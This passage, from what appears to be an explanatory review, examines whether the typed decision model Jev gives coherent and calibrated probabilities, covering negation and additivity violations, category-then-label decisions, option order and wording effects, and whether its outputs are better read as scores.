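| "X" and "Y or Z" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| "X", "Y" and "Z" add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Y or Z" equals "Y" plus "Z" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Not X" equals "Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| "Y" is no likelier than "Y or Z" or "not X" | 0.013 | 0.033 |
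| Noul and Choice agree on X | 0.091 | 0.131 |

A conjunction can't be likelier than either of its parts. With these labels, "Y" is true exactly when "X or Y" and "Y or Z" are both true, so "Y" can't be likelier than "Y or Z". Jev broke this rule for "Y or Z" or "not X" by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen did so in 14.5%.

Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 in 19.0% of the 480 pairs. In 31 pairs, it gave both more than 0.5, so a program with a cut-off of 0.5 would accept both. Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers repeated a question, Jev's answer changed by 0.012 on average, which would move the sum away from 1 by only about 0.013. Sending all ten questions in one request made no difference, as one would expect if Jev answers each question separately.

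Such violations can cost money. Suppose Jev gives 0.60 to a statement and 0.50 to its negation, and a program buys a bet on each at those prices. If each bet returns 1 when it wins, the program pays 1.10 and gets back 1 whichever is true, a loss of 0.10.

Most of Jev's negation error comes from giving single labels too much probability. Exactly one of the three labels is true in every case, so statements about single labels are true a third of the time, but Jev gave them an average probability of 0.380. The three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 in 159 of the 160 cases. This excess is also a calibration error, and the researchers found it without knowing which labels were right.

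Violations were largest when Jev's probabilities were near the middle of the scale. For negation pairs, the average violation was 0.142 when Jev gave "X" a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.018 when the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Many cut-offs also fall near the middle, where two ways of asking the same question are most likely to lead to different actions.

Jev's lead over Qwen depends partly on how Qwen's confidence is measured. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as text, its average negation violation fell from 0.293 to 0.122. Li and colleagues also tested only one chat model, with its reasoning turned off, and they cite earlier work in which GPT-5's probabilities followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

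Their study has no control for ordinary rewording. "Not X" and "Y or Z" mean the same thing here, yet Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060, almost as much as the negation violation. Part of the problem may therefore be sensitivity to wording in general. An earlier audit found a negation violation of only 0.016 when Jev sorted texts by topic, no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. In another audit, the probabilities of a statement and its opposite added up to between 0.71 and 1.42.

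Obeying the rules doesn't make a model useful. A model that always gives 1/3 to a single label and 2/3 to the other two together passes every test in the table. *JevBench* (2026) likewise found that a model with uniform answers had high coherence but only chance accuracy. Jev was more informative, since the label it gave the highest Noul probability matched the reference label in 63.8% of cases.

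### Splitting a decision into steps

A developer with 150 possible labels may prefer to ask for a broad category first, then for the label within it. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested whether Jev 1.13's answers to these questions are compatible with its answers when asked for the label directly, using 2,500 short texts from three public datasets. He asked for the detailed label directly, for the broad category, and for the label assuming each category in turn. A category's probability multiplied by the label's probability within that category should equal the label's probability from the direct question.

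The last column below shows the average amount of probability that must move between categories for Jev's category answer to match the sum of its detailed answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, through categories | ECE, direct | Probability to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (factual questions) | 72.2% | 60.4% | 0.058 | 0.219 |
| CLINC150 (user requests) | 91.0% | 68.1% | 0.020 | 0.349 |
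| MASSIVE (voice commands) | 83.3% | 66.9% | 0.036 | 0.257 |

On CLINC150, Jev was accurate and very well calibrated when asked directly. When it was asked about categories for the same messages, it assigned more than a third of its probability differently, and its calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.137.

One message asked for help paying an electricity bill. Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00. For the category, it gave the highest probability to "utility" and 0 to "banking", where the dataset puts bill payments. The combined answer was "calculator". The error looks like the result of an ambiguous category name, and better descriptions might prevent it. Most of Jev's errors on this dataset were in the category. It chose the wrong category for 317 of the 1,000 messages, and the wrong label within the right category for only 37.

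Splitting the question raised the accuracy of the open model Laya on CLINC150 from 23.1% to 44.4%, so it isn't always harmful. But a developer who needs a category's probability from Jev should probably ask the detailed question and add up the probabilities of the options in that category. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) tested a similar remedy on decision models that read images. When a question merged several options into one, adding up those options' probabilities from the original question improved accuracy, ECE and the Brier score.

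### Question type, order and wording

Noul and Choice often give different probabilities for the same thing. In the axiom study, the average difference was 0.091, and rescaling the three Noul answers to add up to 1 didn't reduce it. It isn't clear which type is better calibrated. Molas cites an experiment in which Noul was much better, and Tang and Zheng review another with the same result. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that Deußer and colleagues found that Choice was well calibrated and Noul needed adjusted cut-offs.

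Numbers from different types also mean different things when several options are correct. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* tested three decision models on a choice between two correct passages. All three gave one passage more than 0.90 and the other less than 0.10. The probabilities in a Choice must sum to 1, so a low number doesn't show that an option is wrong. A developer who wants to know whether each passage is suitable should use a separate Noul for each.

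*Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences, but for models called JevK5, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. These are probably not TypeSafe's Jev, because the researchers had access to the models' internals. Each model judged whether a question could be answered, once as a Noul and once as a Choice with "unable to answer" among the options. The two decisions conflicted in 36.5% of cases for the smallest model and 17.2% for the largest.

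Such conflicts can help identify wrong decisions. When the researchers asked JevK5 whether a text contained invented facts, and separately whether it was factually correct, the size of the disagreement between its answers predicted wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.91. A developer could ask both questions and have a person review cases where the answers conflict, though nobody has shown that this works as well with Jev.

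TypeSafe acknowledges that the order of options can affect Jev's answer. Joy took 30 texts from each dataset and reordered the options for each text four times. Jev's top answer changed in 5.8% of comparisons on CLINC150 and MASSIVE and in 20.0% on TREC. Repeating a request without reordering changed the answer in only 1 of 180 comparisons.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of reordering options. If reordering turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. Deußer and colleagues found that accuracy was stable when they reordered options, while *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that substantially more of the initially correct choices became wrong when the options were reordered than when the same order was repeated. Voting across several orders helped Jev only a little.

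The wording of the options also affects a model's answers. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* found that a typed decision model can follow an option's name even when the option's definition conflicts with it. Adding descriptions to news categories shifted between 4% and 10% of the probability in the JevK5 models, although the categories stayed the same.

### Scores or probabilities

Molas concludes that Jev's numbers are good for ranking cases but should be treated as scores, not probabilities. On another reading, Jev can be calibrated over ordinary questions and still fail on rare ones about chance, because calibration error is averaged over all questions. If one question in a thousand were like the die, with a gap of 0.64 between confidence and accuracy, it would add only 0.0006 to the ECE.

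If the numbers are only scores, there is no reason to expect them to be calibrated on ordinary questions, and the error should change with the form of the question. If the error arises because some questions are rare, Jev should do well on familiar tasks and badly on dice, and training on questions about chance should help. Jev's ECE of 0.020 on CLINC150 and 0.028 across Deußer and colleagues' Choice questions supports the second explanation, as does the improvement in other models after fine-tuning on mathematical distributions.

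But the second view doesn't explain why Jev's answers contradict each other on ordinary texts. Some disagreement between the two forms is compatible with calibration. If half of a batch of statements are true, a model that gives every statement 0.5 as a Noul, and always gives the truth 1.00 as a Choice, is calibrated in both forms, although its answers differ by 0.5 every time. But in each form, the average probability has to match the fraction that are true. Jev's average of 0.380 for labels that are right a third of the time can't be calibrated, and the texts in that study weren't about chance.

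Unfamiliar questions therefore explain the die result better, while the differences between question forms support Molas's caution. I would treat the numbers as estimates that depend on how the question is asked. They were close to observed frequencies in several tests, so calling them "only scores" goes too far. Deußer and colleagues used one fixed template per dataset, so their low ECE doesn't show that another template would give the same calibration.

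Users may also encounter the die problem without noticing. If two job candidates are equally good, a Choice between them is in effect a coin flip, but Jev may still report a strong preference. Swapping the order of the candidates would reveal a preference for whichever is listed first, but not a preference for a particular name.

TypeSafe advises developers not to reuse a cut-off from one question type for another. Li and colleagues also advise against treating a set of separate Noul answers as a distribution, and recommend Choice when exactly one option can be right.
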